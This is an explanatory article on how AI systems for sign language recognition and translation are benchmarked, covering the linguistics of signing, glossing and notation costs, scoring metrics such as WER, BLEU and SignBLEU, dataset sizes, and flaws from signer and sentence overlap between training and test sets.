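# Evaluating AI systems for sign language recognition and translation without a written standard or a large corpus

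## Sign languages and the tasks AI systems are tested on

Sign languages are natural languages that people produce with the hands, face and upper body and perceive by sight. Most are the languages of Deaf communities. The capital D marks membership of a signing community rather than an inability to hear. Engineers have been building systems to recognise or translate signing since the 1980s. They test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. The answers for an English benchmark are easy to write down in English. Sign languages have no generally accepted written form, and most have little recorded video. The makers of sign language benchmarks therefore take their answers and scoring rules from spoken languages, which here means all languages that are not signed, in speech or text.

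There is no universal sign language. UN DESA's *UN marks its first International Day of Sign Languages* (2018) cites the World Federation of the Deaf's count of more than 300 sign languages and gives an estimate of 72 million deaf people. The language catalogues Ethnologue and Glottolog list fewer sign languages, 159 and 215 respectively. The true number is unknown because linguists have not yet described many of them. Places that share a spoken language can have different sign languages. Britain and the United States share English, but British Sign Language (BSL) and American Sign Language (ASL) are different languages, and ASL descends in part from French Sign Language. The Netherlands and Flanders share Dutch, but *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages* (De Coster, Shterionov and colleagues, 2022) notes that Flemish Sign Language is much closer to the sign language of French-speaking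 Belgium than to that of the Netherlands.

The NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, describes ASL as a complete language, separate from English, with its own rules for word formation and word order. Some people sign English using Manually Coded English, a system that borrows its signs from ASL. *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (Tanzer, Shengelia and colleagues, 2024) describes a range between the two, and a test video can come from anywhere along it. Signers also differ in fluency. Tanzer and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6 percent of deaf children in the United States, and fewer than 2 percent worldwide, are exposed to a sign language in early childhood. The number of fluent signers is therefore probably far below 72 million.

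### How signing carries meaning

William Stokoe showed in 1960 that the signs of ASL have internal structure. Each has a handshape, a place on or near the body, and a movement; later linguists added the orientation of the palm. Changing one of these can produce a different word. The ASL signs KING and QUEEN, for example, differ only in handshape. (Linguists label a sign with a word from a spoken language, written in capitals, and call the label a gloss.) In Israeli Sign Language, according to *The Body as Evidence for the Nature of Language*, ESCAPE and BETRAY differ only in movement. Two signs or sentences that differ in a single feature form a minimal pair, and such pairs are common. In *Phonological Perception of Sign Language Models*, Yin, Carter and colleagues (2026) gathered 259 pairs from a collection of 2,731 ASL signs, of which 137 differ in handshape, 73 in movement and 31 in location.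 KING and QUEEN may be indistinguishable in a video too blurred to show the fingers.

Signers also use the space in front of them as grammar. Someone telling a story about their parents might assign the mother a place on the left and the father a place on the right, then point to a place to refer to that person. In an example from De Coster and colleagues, the signer expresses "mom gives something to dad" by moving the sign GIVE from the mother's place to the father's. English *she* becomes ambiguous once two women are under discussion, but a signer can keep many people distinct as long as the viewer remembers who is where. A viewer who missed the placements can't tell whom the signer is pointing to.

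Classifiers are handshapes that stand for a kind of object and move as the object does. In ASL, the extended thumb, index and middle finger, with the thumb on top, stand for a vehicle. Tanzer and colleagues write that a signer can repeat this handshape across space to show a packed parking lot, swerve it to show a car on a winding road, or slam it into something to show a crash. No dictionary has an entry for the swerving car, which the signer makes up on the spot and the viewer understands.

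Signers use fingerspelling for names and for words that have no established sign, spelling the written word letter by letter with handshapes. Fingerspelling also varies between sign languages, with ASL using one hand and BSL using two.

Signers express much of the grammar with the brows, eyes, mouth, head and torso, using what linguists call non-manual markers. In ASL, "You are ready" and "Are you ready?" can have exactly the same hand movements, with only raised eyebrows marking the question (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*). The NIDCD also mentions widened eyes and a forward lean as question markers. A headshake can make a positive sentence negative without changing the hand movements. The mouth can also distinguish words. *How2Sign* (2020), the paper that introduced a widely used ASL corpus, gives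 NOT-YET and LATE as the same hand sign, but only NOT-YET has a mouth movement. Signers may also silently form a spoken word with the lips, which linguists call mouthing.

Much of this happens simultaneously, so a signed sentence is only partly a sequence of items. Established signs, the kind listed in dictionaries, may make up less than 60 percent of signed discourse, according to a 2014 count cited in the survey *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026). The rest includes pointing, classifiers and fingerspelling, which a system limited to a fixed list of signs cannot match to any entry.

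### No standard way to write it down

People have proposed many ways of writing signs. Stokoe devised a notation for ASL in the 1960s, with symbols for the parts of each sign. SignWriting, which grew out of a dance notation in the 1970s, arranges small pictures of hands, face and body. The Hamburg Notation System, or HamNoSys, followed in 1989 and serves mainly linguists. De Coster and colleagues report that none of these is generally accepted as a standard. Filhol (2018) goes further in *A human-editable Sign Language representation for software editing*, stating that no sign language has a written form that its users know and have adopted. SignWriting comes nearest, as teachers have tried it in deaf classrooms and it has its own block in Unicode, the standard list of computer characters.

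Filhol reports that some signers see no need for writing because nearly everyone now carries a camera, and that some regard writing as an intrusion from the culture of spoken languages. Filhol replies that video is hard to work with because correcting a small mistake means filming again, and finding a passage means winding back and forth. Video is also a problem for benchmarks because a program can't compare two videos as easily as two strings of text. To decide whether videos of two different people contain the same sentence, it would already need to understand signing, which is the ability being tested.

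To test speech recognition, a program counts the differences between the system's transcript of a recording and one that a person typed. Two careful typists would produce nearly the same transcript, but there is no agreed way to transcribe an ASL sentence in ASL. Testers can use a row of glosses instead, but glossing has no universal standard either, so two annotators may label the same signing differently, and the program will count the difference as the system's mistake. Testers can also use a translation into a spoken language such as English, but then a low score doesn't show whether the system misread the signing or only chose different English words.

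### The four tasks

Isolated recognition means naming the single sign shown in a short video. The system picks one label from a fixed list, and its score is usually accuracy, the share of videos it labels correctly. ASL Citizen, one of the larger collections for this task, holds 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs by 52 people, according to *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 sign-language datasets. The task tests only vocabulary, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a system can tell from a signed sentence who gave what to whom.

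In continuous recognition, the input is a whole signed sentence and the output is a sequence of glosses. This is harder because in fluent signing, signs run into one another without clear gaps. Tanzer and colleagues trace the habit of working sentence by sentence partly to an analogy with speech recognition. They note that the two differ, because a speech transcript is useful to speakers of the language, whereas signers in general do not use glosses.

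Sign language translation (SLT) turns signed video into text in a spoken language. Early systems worked in two steps, from video to glosses and from glosses to text. In 2018 Camgöz and colleagues framed SLT as a task that a single neural network could learn end to end. Many later systems use no glosses, an approach called gloss-free translation. In August 2026 Google DeepMind launched a gloss-free model, SL2T, that lets Pixel 11 phone owners sign to the device in ASL instead of typing, according to 凤凰网's *手语人工智能首次进入消费级* (2026), a Chinese news report.

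Sign language production turns text into signing, shown as an animated figure or realistic video of a person. The lack of a written form affects this task most, because the output is signing and there is no text to compare it with. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues find no agreed measure for whether generated signing is correct, comprehensible or natural.

Some papers mislabel fingerspelling or single-sign recognition as translation. De Coster and colleagues excluded such papers from their 2021 review of the translation literature. After they applied this and their other criteria, 32 of 716 search results remained.

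### The parts of a benchmark

RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014T, for years the standard benchmark for sign language translation, is a typical example. It consists of video clips from German television weather forecasts, each showing an interpreter signing one sentence. Each clip comes with human reference answers, which a program uses to score the system's output. The reference is a German sentence for translation and a sequence of glosses for recognition.

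Benchmark creators then divide the clips into a training set and a test set, which stays out of training so that the system cannot repeat answers it has already seen. How they divide the clips matters a great deal when few people appear in the videos. If the same interpreter appears in both sets, the system may score well partly because it has learned that person's hands and habits. A signer-independent split prevents this by keeping everyone in the test set out of the training set.

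The last part is the score. The usual measure for continuous recognition is word error rate (WER), the number of glosses one would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. A system that gets one gloss wrong and leaves out another in a sentence of ten has a WER of 20 percent, and lower is better. The best results that Ni and colleagues list are 17.9 percent for the weather forecasts and 24.1 percent for CSL-Daily, a Chinese collection about everyday life. The most common score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the output shares sequences of up to four words with the reference. BLEURT uses a trained language model to estimate how close the output is to the reference in meaning. Both came out of work on translation between written languages.

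None of these scores has a natural threshold for success. The obvious comparison is a human baseline, the score a person gets on exactly the same task as the system, but Tanzer and colleagues knew of none for sign language translation before they made one in 2024.

### What "low-resource" means in hours

Engineers call a language low-resource when little data exists to train and test on. They measure sign language data in hours of video with some kind of text attached. The largest public collection that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list, YouTube-SL-25, has 3,207 hours, an average of about 130 for each of its 25 languages. The weather benchmark has 11 hours. *BuzzASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition in more than 100 languages, equates 100 hours of English speech with roughly a million words. At that rate, 11 hours is about 110,000 words, the length of a novel. This conversion gives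 only a sense of scale, because signing may not match the pace of English speech.

The fairest comparison is with YODAS, a speech corpus that also comes from YouTube. It contains more than 370,000 hours, or about 115 times as much, according to the figures in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026). *OLMoASR* (2025) describes an open set of 3 million hours of audio with transcripts, filtered down to 1 million. The model Kimi-Audio trained on about 13 million hours, according to *ConvexLLM* (2026).

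| Collection | Content | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014T | German Sign Language, weather forecasts | 11 |
| YouTube-ASL | American Sign Language | 984 |
| YouTube-SL-25 | 25 sign languages | 3,207 |
| SL2T training data (not public) | more than 50 sign languages | 100,000 |
| YODAS | speech, more than 100 languages | over 370,000 |
| OLMoASR-Pool | speech with transcripts | 3,000,000 |
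| Kimi-Audio training data | audio | about 13,000,000 |

The gap is even larger when measured in text. Collections for translation between spoken languages often contain tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, while YouTube-SL-25 has 2.16 million sentences. The shortage is partly one of public data, since Google can train on 100,000 hours of data, according to the 凤凰网 report, which is about thirty times as much as anyone else can download. Outside researchers still have to build their tests from the small public sets.

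Hours of recordings alone can be a misleading way to compare ASL with spoken languages, because spoken languages with few recordings may still have plenty of written text. Many have far fewer hours than ASL, which has nearly a thousand in YouTube-ASL alone. One collection listed in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) has 20 hours of Amharic, 16.8 of Wolof and 11.75 of Swahili, but all three languages are also written. *BuzzASR* supplemented scarce recordings with ordinary text, and its text corpus included every language in its main speech collection of 102 except Kamba. The text that accompanies YouTube-ASL is in English rather than written ASL.

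## Labels that stand in for writing: glosses, notation systems and spoken-language translations

Before a program can score a system's answer, someone has to write down the correct one, and the score can't measure anything the written answer leaves out. Benchmark makers have used glosses, which name the signs; notation systems, which describe how the body makes them; and spoken-language translations, which give the meaning of the sentence.

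### What it costs to gloss a video

Annotators usually work in a program such as ELAN, which shows the video above a set of timelines. They mark the frames where each sign starts and stops, then type a label for it. In the more careful corpora, this label is an ID gloss, which the annotator looks up in a database of signs so that each sign has the same name wherever it occurs.

Marking where each sign begins and ends is slow on its own, because fluent signing has no clear gaps. Woll, Fox and Cormier (2022), in *Segmentation of Signs for Research Purposes*, timed a deaf native signer with long experience of the work, who needed 14 minutes per clip for this step on four BSL clips averaging 25 seconds. They also cite an estimate of 60 minutes per minute of video for the same step in a Polish Sign Language corpus, and of about 200 minutes for the complete job with ID glosses if the database already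 exists.

Looser glossing is faster. The ASL linguists who worked on *How2Sign* took an hour to gloss 90 seconds of video. *RAIDAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which videos are most worth annotating, reports that an annotator with two months' experience took four hours to annotate three of the German weather forecasts, each about a minute long.

| Work | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|
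| Marking sign boundaries, BSL clips | 33 |
| Marking sign boundaries, Polish Sign Language corpus | 60 |
| Glossing *How2Sign* | 40 |
| Glossing German weather forecasts | 80 |
| Complete ID-glossing | 200 |

Glossing the 984 hours of YouTube-ASL would take one person working full-time about 20 years at 40 minutes per minute of video, and nearly a century at 200. Ni and colleagues note that the makers of large collections skip glosses in favour of scale, so the glossed benchmarks are small. In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) tested six translation systems on the German weather forecasts and CSL-Daily because, they write, no other translation benchmark has glosses.

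Software can do part of the work. The tool that Woll and colleagues tried needed about 45 seconds per clip and found an acceptable match for 78 percent of the signs that the human had marked. It split the fingerspelled word B-S-L into three signs, and it missed the boundary between neighbouring signs that look alike on the hands but have different mouthings. Nobody timed how long a person would need to correct its output. The pipeline in *Bootstrapping Sign Language Annotations with Sign Language Models* (Lea, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It takes a signed video and its English text and returns a ranked list of likely glosses and fingerspelled words with their times. This is a sensible way to make training data, but it is risky for a test set, because an annotator who picks from a model's list may overlook a sign missing from it, and the test will then not detect the same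 omission in other models.

### Different annotators, different words

Glosses look like words, which makes them easy to misread. In *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give a sentence in Swiss German Sign Language whose glosses come out in English as CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING. The sentence is not a question. It means that the children are happy because the holidays are near. *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* (2025), a study of ASL in science and engineering, lists this mismatch among the problems with glosses, along with inconsistent word choice and the lack of information about what the hands did. It recommends linking every gloss to a video. The videos help a linguist, but a scoring program compares only the words.

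Each corpus chooses its glosses differently. The annotators of the Public DGS Corpus, a large collection of German Sign Language, give variants of one sign separate labels such as VIEL1A and VIEL1B (*viel* means "much"). The weather glosses are much simpler and record little besides the hands and some mouthings. *A Tale of Two Languages* (2024) describes a BSL test set of six hours and 32,400 signs, whose annotators were asked to type any English that fitted and to prefer words from the subtitle. It acknowledges that the results are not careful linguistic glosses. Preferring subtitle words may also inflate the score of a system trained on subtitles, because the reference labels are then more likely to be words the system has learned.

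The team behind CSL-Daily first labeled each sign with a Chinese word, which produced more than 3,000 glosses, many of them different words for the same sign. *Improving Sign Language Translation with Monolingual Data by Sign Back-Translation* (2021), which introduced the collection, describes how the team trained a network to predict the glosses, then checked whether the pairs it confused most often named the same sign. Three rounds of this reduced the list to 2,000. *A Hong Kong Sign Language Corpus Collected from Sign-interpreted TV News* (2024) instead groups interchangeable glosses and, before scoring, replaces each gloss in both the system's output and the reference with its group's representative. Testers of speech recognition have a similar problem with spoken languages that lack a fixed spelling.

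Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on translation between glosses and text to see whether researchers take any of this into account. All 14 used the weather forecasts, and 12 dealt only with German and German Sign Language. Eight did not adequately discuss the limits of glosses, which in the reviewers' view made their results look more useful than they were. A single row of labels can't record everything that the hands, face and surrounding space express at the same time, so some of the meaning is lost before translation begins. Signers generally do not use glosses, so a system that turns German into glosses is of no immediate use to them. Some professionals do use them. *Segment, Embed, and Align* (2025), a paper on matching subtitles to signing, mentions gloss files that the deaf translators of a Swiss programme use at work.

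Ten of the 14 papers also gave too little detail for a reader to know how they had computed BLEU. To show how much this matters, Müller and colleagues scored the same output twice, getting 25.61 with a common default setting on and 10.18 with it off. With the setting on, the scoring program splits off symbols, such as the dollar sign that begins some glosses, and counts them as matching words. Many papers claim progress over earlier work based on much smaller differences.

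Müller and colleagues recommend that researchers state the limits of glosses and test on more than the weather forecasts. Researchers should also compute BLEU with SacreBLEU, turn off its tokenization, publish the settings, and avoid comparing their scores with ones computed in an unknown way. They should clean glosses according to the rules of each corpus and compare their systems with strong baselines. Müller and colleagues add that nobody has checked whether BLEU on glosses tracks quality, and they end by asking whether gloss translation is worth the effort.

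### A perfect score for a missed question

Word error rate, the usual score for continuous recognition, has a simple formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of glosses the system replaced with a different gloss, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number in the reference. Suppose a system is given a video of the Swiss sentence and returns CHILDREN NOW HAPPY WHY HOLIDAYS. It replaced REJOICE with HAPPY, left out APPROACHING and added NOW, so its WER is 3/5, or 60 percent. But HAPPY and REJOICE could easily be two annotators' names for one sign. If they are, the system recognized that sign correctly, and its WER should be 40 percent.

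We don't know how often this happens in most benchmarks, because corpus makers rarely report how much their annotators agree, as Ni and colleagues found. Unless we know what WER a second human annotator would get against the same reference, we can't tell how much of even the best system's WER is the system's own error.

Label choice makes a system look worse than it is, but missing labels make it look better. For example, the ASL sentences "You are ready" and "Are you ready?" can differ only in the eyebrows. If the annotators did not record eyebrows, the reference for both is YOU READY. A system that mistakes the question for a statement still matches the reference exactly, so its WER is 0 percent. The score would not improve if the system learned to recognize the question, and it does not penalize a system that ignores the face.

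Adding a label for the brows would fix this case. With YOU READY [BROWS-UP] as the reference, the same output is missing one gloss out of three, a WER of 33 percent. The Swiss instructions in *Segment, Embed, and Align* similarly tell annotators to write [NO] when a headshake means "no". But they ask for this only where the face or head stands in for a word, and a row of labels still cannot show that the brows were up during both signs.

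### Scoring the hands and face together

*SignBLEU* (Kim, Huerta-Enochian and colleagues, 2024), a score for systems that translate text into glossed signing, records overlapping signals in a grid instead of a single row of glosses. Each row of the grid is a channel, such as the right hand, the left hand, the brows or the mouth. A new column begins whenever something starts or stops in any channel. In "Are you ready?", the hand row has YOU and then READY, while the brow row has one label, RAISED, that spans both columns.

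The program then collects two kinds of pieces from the grid. Temporal n-grams are runs of labels along one row, such as YOU followed by READY. Channel n-grams are sets of labels from the same column, such as READY together with RAISED. The score depends on how many of the output's pieces also occur in the reference, combined as in BLEU, with a penalty for outputs that have fewer labels than the reference. A system that returned the correct hand signs with lowered brows would match neither of the two channel pairs. If it returned the hand signs and no brows, it would have two labels against the reference's three, and the penalty would multiply its score by e^(1 − 3/2), or about 0.61, limiting it to 61 out of 100.

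Whether SignBLEU agrees with human judgment better than plain BLEU depends on the test. In one experiment, four native signers of Korean Sign Language each answered 147 questions, ranking four videos by how close they were to a reference video. Across all the questions, plain BLEU on the hands alone matched the signers' rankings best. Kim and colleagues had picked the candidates for 115 of the questions at random, and the signers said afterwards that they could rank almost all of these without looking at the face. In the other 32 questions, the candidates shared more than 90 percent of their glosses with the reference. SignBLEU did best on these, in versions that counted every channel and gave weight to signals that occur at the same time.

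In a second experiment, 18 people rated 53 machine translations for naturalness and for faithfulness to a correct version. SignBLEU again agreed with their ratings better than the older scores did, but the versions of SignBLEU that agreed best counted only the two hands. The evidence for scoring both hands together is therefore reasonable, while the evidence for adding the face rests mainly on 32 questions and four judges. The SignBLEU paper's claim that its score consistently outperforms the older ones is too generous. The videos may have been unsuitable for showing what the face adds, since they were translated weather reports and emergency alerts, where the researchers suspect the face matters less than in spontaneous signing.

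The experiment was also laborious. Evaluators can't watch a grid of glosses, so two experienced signers performed each machine translation on camera, errors included, and refilmed most of them at least once. Kim and colleagues advise others not to repeat this.

A bigger obstacle is that SignBLEU needs a corpus with labels for every channel. Kim and colleagues used three corpora. The Public DGS Corpus has labels for the hands and mouth, and a Korean corpus adds the head, eyebrows and cheeks. The ASL corpus has the most detailed labels but only 1,124 training sentences. Since the weather forecast corpus appeared in 2018, new corpora have tended to be larger and to label fewer channels, so SignBLEU can't score systems on the corpora that hold most of the data.

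### Writing down the form of a sign

A notation system records what the body does, so the reference can include raised eyebrows as well as the hands. The computer version of SignWriting gives each symbol in the picture of a sign a code and two numbers for its position. The sign HELLO, for example, consists of the hand symbol S14c20 at position 481, 471 and the movement symbol S27106 at 503, 489. The last two characters of a code give the symbol's fill and rotation, which show how the signer holds the hand. The Hamburg system, HamNoSys, writes its symbols for handshape, orientation, location and movement in a line. According to Filhol, developers have used a version of it to drive animated signing figures.

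People don't transcribe signs identically, even after training. In *Signed Language Transcription and the Creation of a Cross-linguistic Comparative Database*, Power, Quinto-Pozos and Law had two students with a year's practice in HamNoSys transcribe the same 100 signs of Flemish Sign Language. The students took an average of 95 seconds per sign. At the pace of the BSL clips, nearly two signs a second, a minute of signing would take about three hours to transcribe. Power and colleagues compared the transcriptions by counting changes, much as WER does. The average similarity was 0.69, and only two of the 100 pairs were identical. If one student's transcriptions were the reference, the other's error rate would be roughly 31 percent. The students agreed more on handshapes than on movements. They were transcribing in fine detail, and a coarser standard would probably increase their agreement.

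Notation is also hard to score automatically. Jiang, Moryossef and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Translation between Spoken Languages and Signed Languages Represented in SignWriting*, trained a system to translate text into SignWriting. They scored its symbols with BLEU and, separately, its symbol positions by their average distance from the reference. They acknowledge that this distance means little when the output has more or fewer symbols than the reference, because the program then compares the positions of symbols that don't correspond. They also asked an ASL user who reads SignWriting to translate one output back into English. In the original Bible verse, a man helps a woman up and presents her alive to the believers, but the translation ended "all believers he warned: he put there". ASL was nevertheless the system's best language, with a BLEU of 35.7 on the symbols.

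Moryossef, Zilberman and Langer (2024), in *signwriting-evaluation*, put together a toolkit with four scores:

- BLEU treats each symbol as a word. A symbol that has moved slightly may not count as a match, and writing the same symbols in a different order also lowers the score.
- chrF compares short runs of characters in the codes, which gives some credit for similar symbols, though similar codes need not look alike.
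- CLIPScore compares pictures of the two written signs using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. To CLIP nearly all SignWriting looks the same, so even unrelated signs score high.
- Symbol distance, the toolkit's own measure, pairs each symbol in the output with the closest one in the reference. It then scores the differences in shape, rotation and position, with a penalty for unequal numbers of symbols.

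Moryossef and colleagues compared these metrics by scoring random pairs of signs, which ought to score low, and by searching about 230,000 signs for the nearest neighbours of several versions of HELLO. Symbol distance gave the most convincing neighbours, but they judged this by eye and say that a comparison with human ratings is still to come.

Test data is also scarce. The main source is SignBank, a set of online dictionaries to which volunteers add signs without a strict writing standard. When Jiang and colleagues used it, it had about 220,000 entries paired with text, most of them single signs. They found some 16,700 ASL sentences, 96 percent of which came from the Bible. Testers can also take answers from dictionaries, but only for single signs.

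More writing would help, but it is unclear whether signers want to do it. Some object that video is enough or that writing belongs to the culture of spoken languages, and Filhol reports the view that any transcription loses detail that video keeps. But he also cites Grushkin, who argues that Deaf people need a script of their own, not glosses, to strengthen their language and culture. Pupils at a school for deaf children in Paris had learned a notation for the form of signs and were free to use it in their diagrams, but Filhol counted only 11 uses in 29 pages. To write about a dog, people drew a dog rather than the hands signing DOG. Few Deaf people would therefore be able to check a benchmark's answers if they were in SignWriting.

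### When the answer is in German or English

Translations are easier to come by than either kind of label, because broadcasters and video makers often supply subtitles. Anyone who reads the spoken language can read the reference, and testers can use existing metrics for written translation. But a signed sentence seldom has only one right translation. The Swiss sentence could become "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching", "The kids are glad it's nearly the holidays" or "With the holidays coming up, the children are delighted". A benchmark typically has one of these as its reference, and the others lose points for sharing few words with it.

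This problem also arises in translation between spoken languages, but signing makes it worse. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues point to the flexible order of phrases in sign languages, which gives the translator more freedom in arranging the sentence. Ranum and colleagues point to words that spoken languages require but signers do not use. They counted 1,155 adpositions, words such as "in" and "from", in the German text of the weather forecasts, and 57 in the glosses. In CSL-Daily, the Chinese text has 1,279 particles and the glosses have 33. Part of the gap comes from the glossing, because a signer can place rain in the north by signing it higher up, and a gloss doesn't record that. Even so, the translator has to choose between rain "in", "over" and "across" the north, and the signing may not show which is meant.

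The scores also depend on whether the signing or the text came first. In the weather forecasts, the reference text is what a German presenter said, and the signing is a hearing interpreter's live translation of it. Müller and colleagues point out that at this speed the interpreters sometimes left things out. Suppose the presenter forecast heavy showers on Tuesday night and the interpreter signed only showers on Tuesday night. The reference still includes "heavy", although nothing in the video conveys it. A system that translates the signing faithfully loses points, and one that adds "heavy" because the word is common in German forecasts gains them.

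Haste also led the interpreters to sometimes follow German word order more closely than a Deaf signer would, so parts of the corpus resemble signed German more than German Sign Language. This probably makes the test easier, since the output also has to be in German order, and a good score may be weak evidence of how well a system would translate conversations between Deaf people. CSL-Daily has a milder version of the problem. Its annotators wrote the Chinese references from both the original texts and the glosses, so the wording could come from the texts as well as from the signing.

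Some of this would take little work to fix. A fluent signer could translate the test videos again without seeing the German, and a second signer could do the same to show how much two good translations differ. Ranum and colleagues worked with 641 reference sentences from the weather forecasts, so translating them again would be a small job compared with glossing.

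## Small corpora, repeated signers and repeated sentences

Retranslating the German weather forecasts would improve the reference translations, but the clips would still show only nine interpreters signing about the weather. A benchmark score also depends on who signs in the test clips and how much of what they sign appeared in the training data.

### The main collections

*Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation* (Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 public collections that pair signed sentences with text. Most of the figures below come from that list, and those for Saudi Sign Language come from *Isharah* (Alyami, Luqman and colleagues, 2025). Phoenix-2014T is the usual short name for the dataset of German weather forecasts. A clip is normally one sentence.

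| Collection | Sign language | Hours | Clips | Signers | Subject | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-2014T | German | 11 | 8,257 | 9 interpreters | television weather forecasts | glosses, German text |
| CSL-Daily | Chinese | 23 | 20,654 | 10 | everyday phrases, studio | glosses, Chinese text |
| How2Sign | American | 80 | 35,000 | 11 | instructions, studio | English text, some glosses |
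| BOBSL | British | 1,467 | 1.2 million | 37 interpreters | television | English text |
| YouTube-ASL | American | 984 | 610,000 | about 2,500 | online video | English text |
| YouTube-SL-25 | more than 25 | 3,207 | 2.16 million | about 3,000 | online video | text |
| Isharah | Saudi | 43 | 30,000 | 11 deaf, 3 hard of hearing, 4 interpreters | everyday and official situations, filmed on phones | glosses, Arabic text |
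| LSE-Health | Spanish | 11 | 7,738 | 10, deaf signers and interpreters | health information | Spanish text, some glosses |
| iSign | Indian | 252 | 118,000 | not given | television and online video | English text |
| ISLTranslate | Indian | 55 | 31,000 | not given | online video | English text |

BOBSL has over a hundred times as much video as Phoenix-2014T but only about four times as many signers. Corpus makers who record their own material have to choose between recording many people and recording many sentences. In *FluentSigners-50*, a Kazakh-Russian Sign Language benchmark, 50 people signed the same 173 sentences, and in an older Chinese collection, 50 people signed 100. CSL-Daily has 6,598 different sentences but only ten signers.

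Researchers mostly use the small collections. By October 2025, according to Alkain and colleagues, other papers had cited Phoenix-2014T 967 times, How2Sign 336 times, CSL-Daily 317 times and iSign 10 times. Age explains some of the difference, since iSign only appeared in 2024. Ni and colleagues also point to convenience, since anyone can download Phoenix-2014T, and its glosses and translations come in a consistent format. Researchers must sign an agreement to use CSL-Daily or BOBSL, and SIGNUM, an older German collection, is no longer accessible. YouTube-ASL is a list of video identifiers, so it shrinks whenever someone deletes one of the videos, and two laboratories that download it a year apart may get different test clips.

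The 120 datasets in Ni and colleagues' survey cover 35 sign languages, fewer than a quarter of the 159 that Ethnologue lists. Most of the material is in a few of these languages, mainly American, German, Chinese and British Sign Language. The survey found very little for South Asia, Africa, or Indigenous and village sign languages. iSign and AfriSign are exceptions. AfriSign has 152 hours across six African sign languages. Neither dataset has glosses, so researchers would have to add them before testing continuous recognition.

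### Who signs in the videos

In *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (2024), Desai, De Meulder and three colleagues, all deaf or hard of hearing, reviewed 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on systems that take signing as input. The papers used 43 public datasets. Sixteen contain only deaf or hard-of-hearing signers, eleven have a mixture, and three have only interpreters. The makers of twelve did not report who had signed. The three interpreter-only datasets, which include BOBSL and the Phoenix forecasts, appear in 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing.

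Most interpreters are hearing, and they may not sign the way Deaf people do among themselves. Desai and colleagues cite cases of Deaf viewers struggling to understand interpreters in the broadcasts that researchers use as training data. They worry that Deaf people will have to adapt their signing to the software. There is little direct evidence on how well systems trained on interpreters perform on Deaf signers. In the Isharah experiments, systems made fewer errors on deaf signers than on interpreters, but most of the people in that collection are deaf.

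Recruiting deaf signers does not make a corpus representative either. Sem-Lex, a collection of single ASL signs, counted people as fluent if they had learned to sign in childhood. But 95 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these children learn to sign late or never. Sem-Lex contributors could sign a word their own way, but the project discarded any sign missing from a fixed list. ASL Citizen contributors copied a model signer. Desai and colleagues point out that ASL dictionaries have historically favoured the signs of white people, so a project can recruit Deaf people of colour and then discard the signs they use with one another.

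I think some of this is unavoidable in a test of single signs, which needs a fixed list of answers. Reporting who signed is much easier, but a survey by Ni and colleagues found that corpus makers seldom record a signer's region, dialect or dominant hand, although about one person in ten is left-handed. The survey proposes a standard form with 24 fields for such details. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that Deaf communities have not yet reviewed the form.

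### The same people in training and test

A system trained on an interpreter's signing may learn that person's habits as well as the signs. For example, if one of the nine interpreters worked mostly in winter, the system could learn to predict snow whenever that person appears. This would raise its score if the same interpreter were in the test set, but it would not work for a new signer.

In the standard split of Phoenix-2014T, all nine interpreters appear in both the training and test sets. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, measured how systems perform without this overlap. They divided the collection in nine ways, called folds. In each fold, one interpreter's clips formed the test set, another's were used to choose the best version of the system during training, and the other seven interpreters' clips formed the training set. They retrained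 three gloss-free systems from scratch for every fold.

| System | BLEU-4, standard split | BLEU-4, new signer (mean of nine folds) | Lowest and highest fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 | 3.59 and 17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 | 7.94 and 13.38 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 | 2.58 and 5.43 |

On new signers, GASLT lost about a third of its standard-split score, GFSLT-VLP half and SignCL four fifths. SignCL went from the best of the three to the worst, while GASLT went from clearly last to level with GFSLT-VLP. Someone using the standard scores to choose a system for the public would have wrongly picked SignCL.

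A shortage of training data does not explain the drop. Two of the folds had more training clips than the standard split, and GFSLT-VLP still scored only 9.19 and 13.95 on them. The SignCL result needs more caution. In its worst fold, it produced the same sentence for nearly every clip, an announcement of the forecast for Saturday the 29th of November. The training run appears to have failed, and Artiaga and colleagues had kept the settings that SignCL's developers chose for the standard split. The losses of a third and a half are therefore better estimates of how much scores fall with new signers. The folds also differ greatly in size, because one interpreter accounts for 2,191 clips and another for 47. GFSLT-VLP's best score comes from those 47 clips.

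Signer overlap also occurs in corpora with many signers. The Public DGS Corpus has 327, but *On the Importance of Signer Overlap for Sign Language Detection* (2023) reports that 88 people appeared in both the training and development data of an existing split used for detecting when someone is signing. The paper provides a new split without overlap.

### New signers, old sentences

Artiaga and colleagues did the same with CSL-Daily, using ten folds for its ten signers, and SignCL's score rose from 22.62 on the standard split to between 35.32 and 79.58 on the five folds with results. The score rose because several people in CSL-Daily sign the same sentences, not because new signers made the task easier. In every fold, at least 93 percent of the distinct test sentences also occurred in training, signed by somebody else. A system could score well by matching a clip to a sentence from training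 and returning that sentence's translation.

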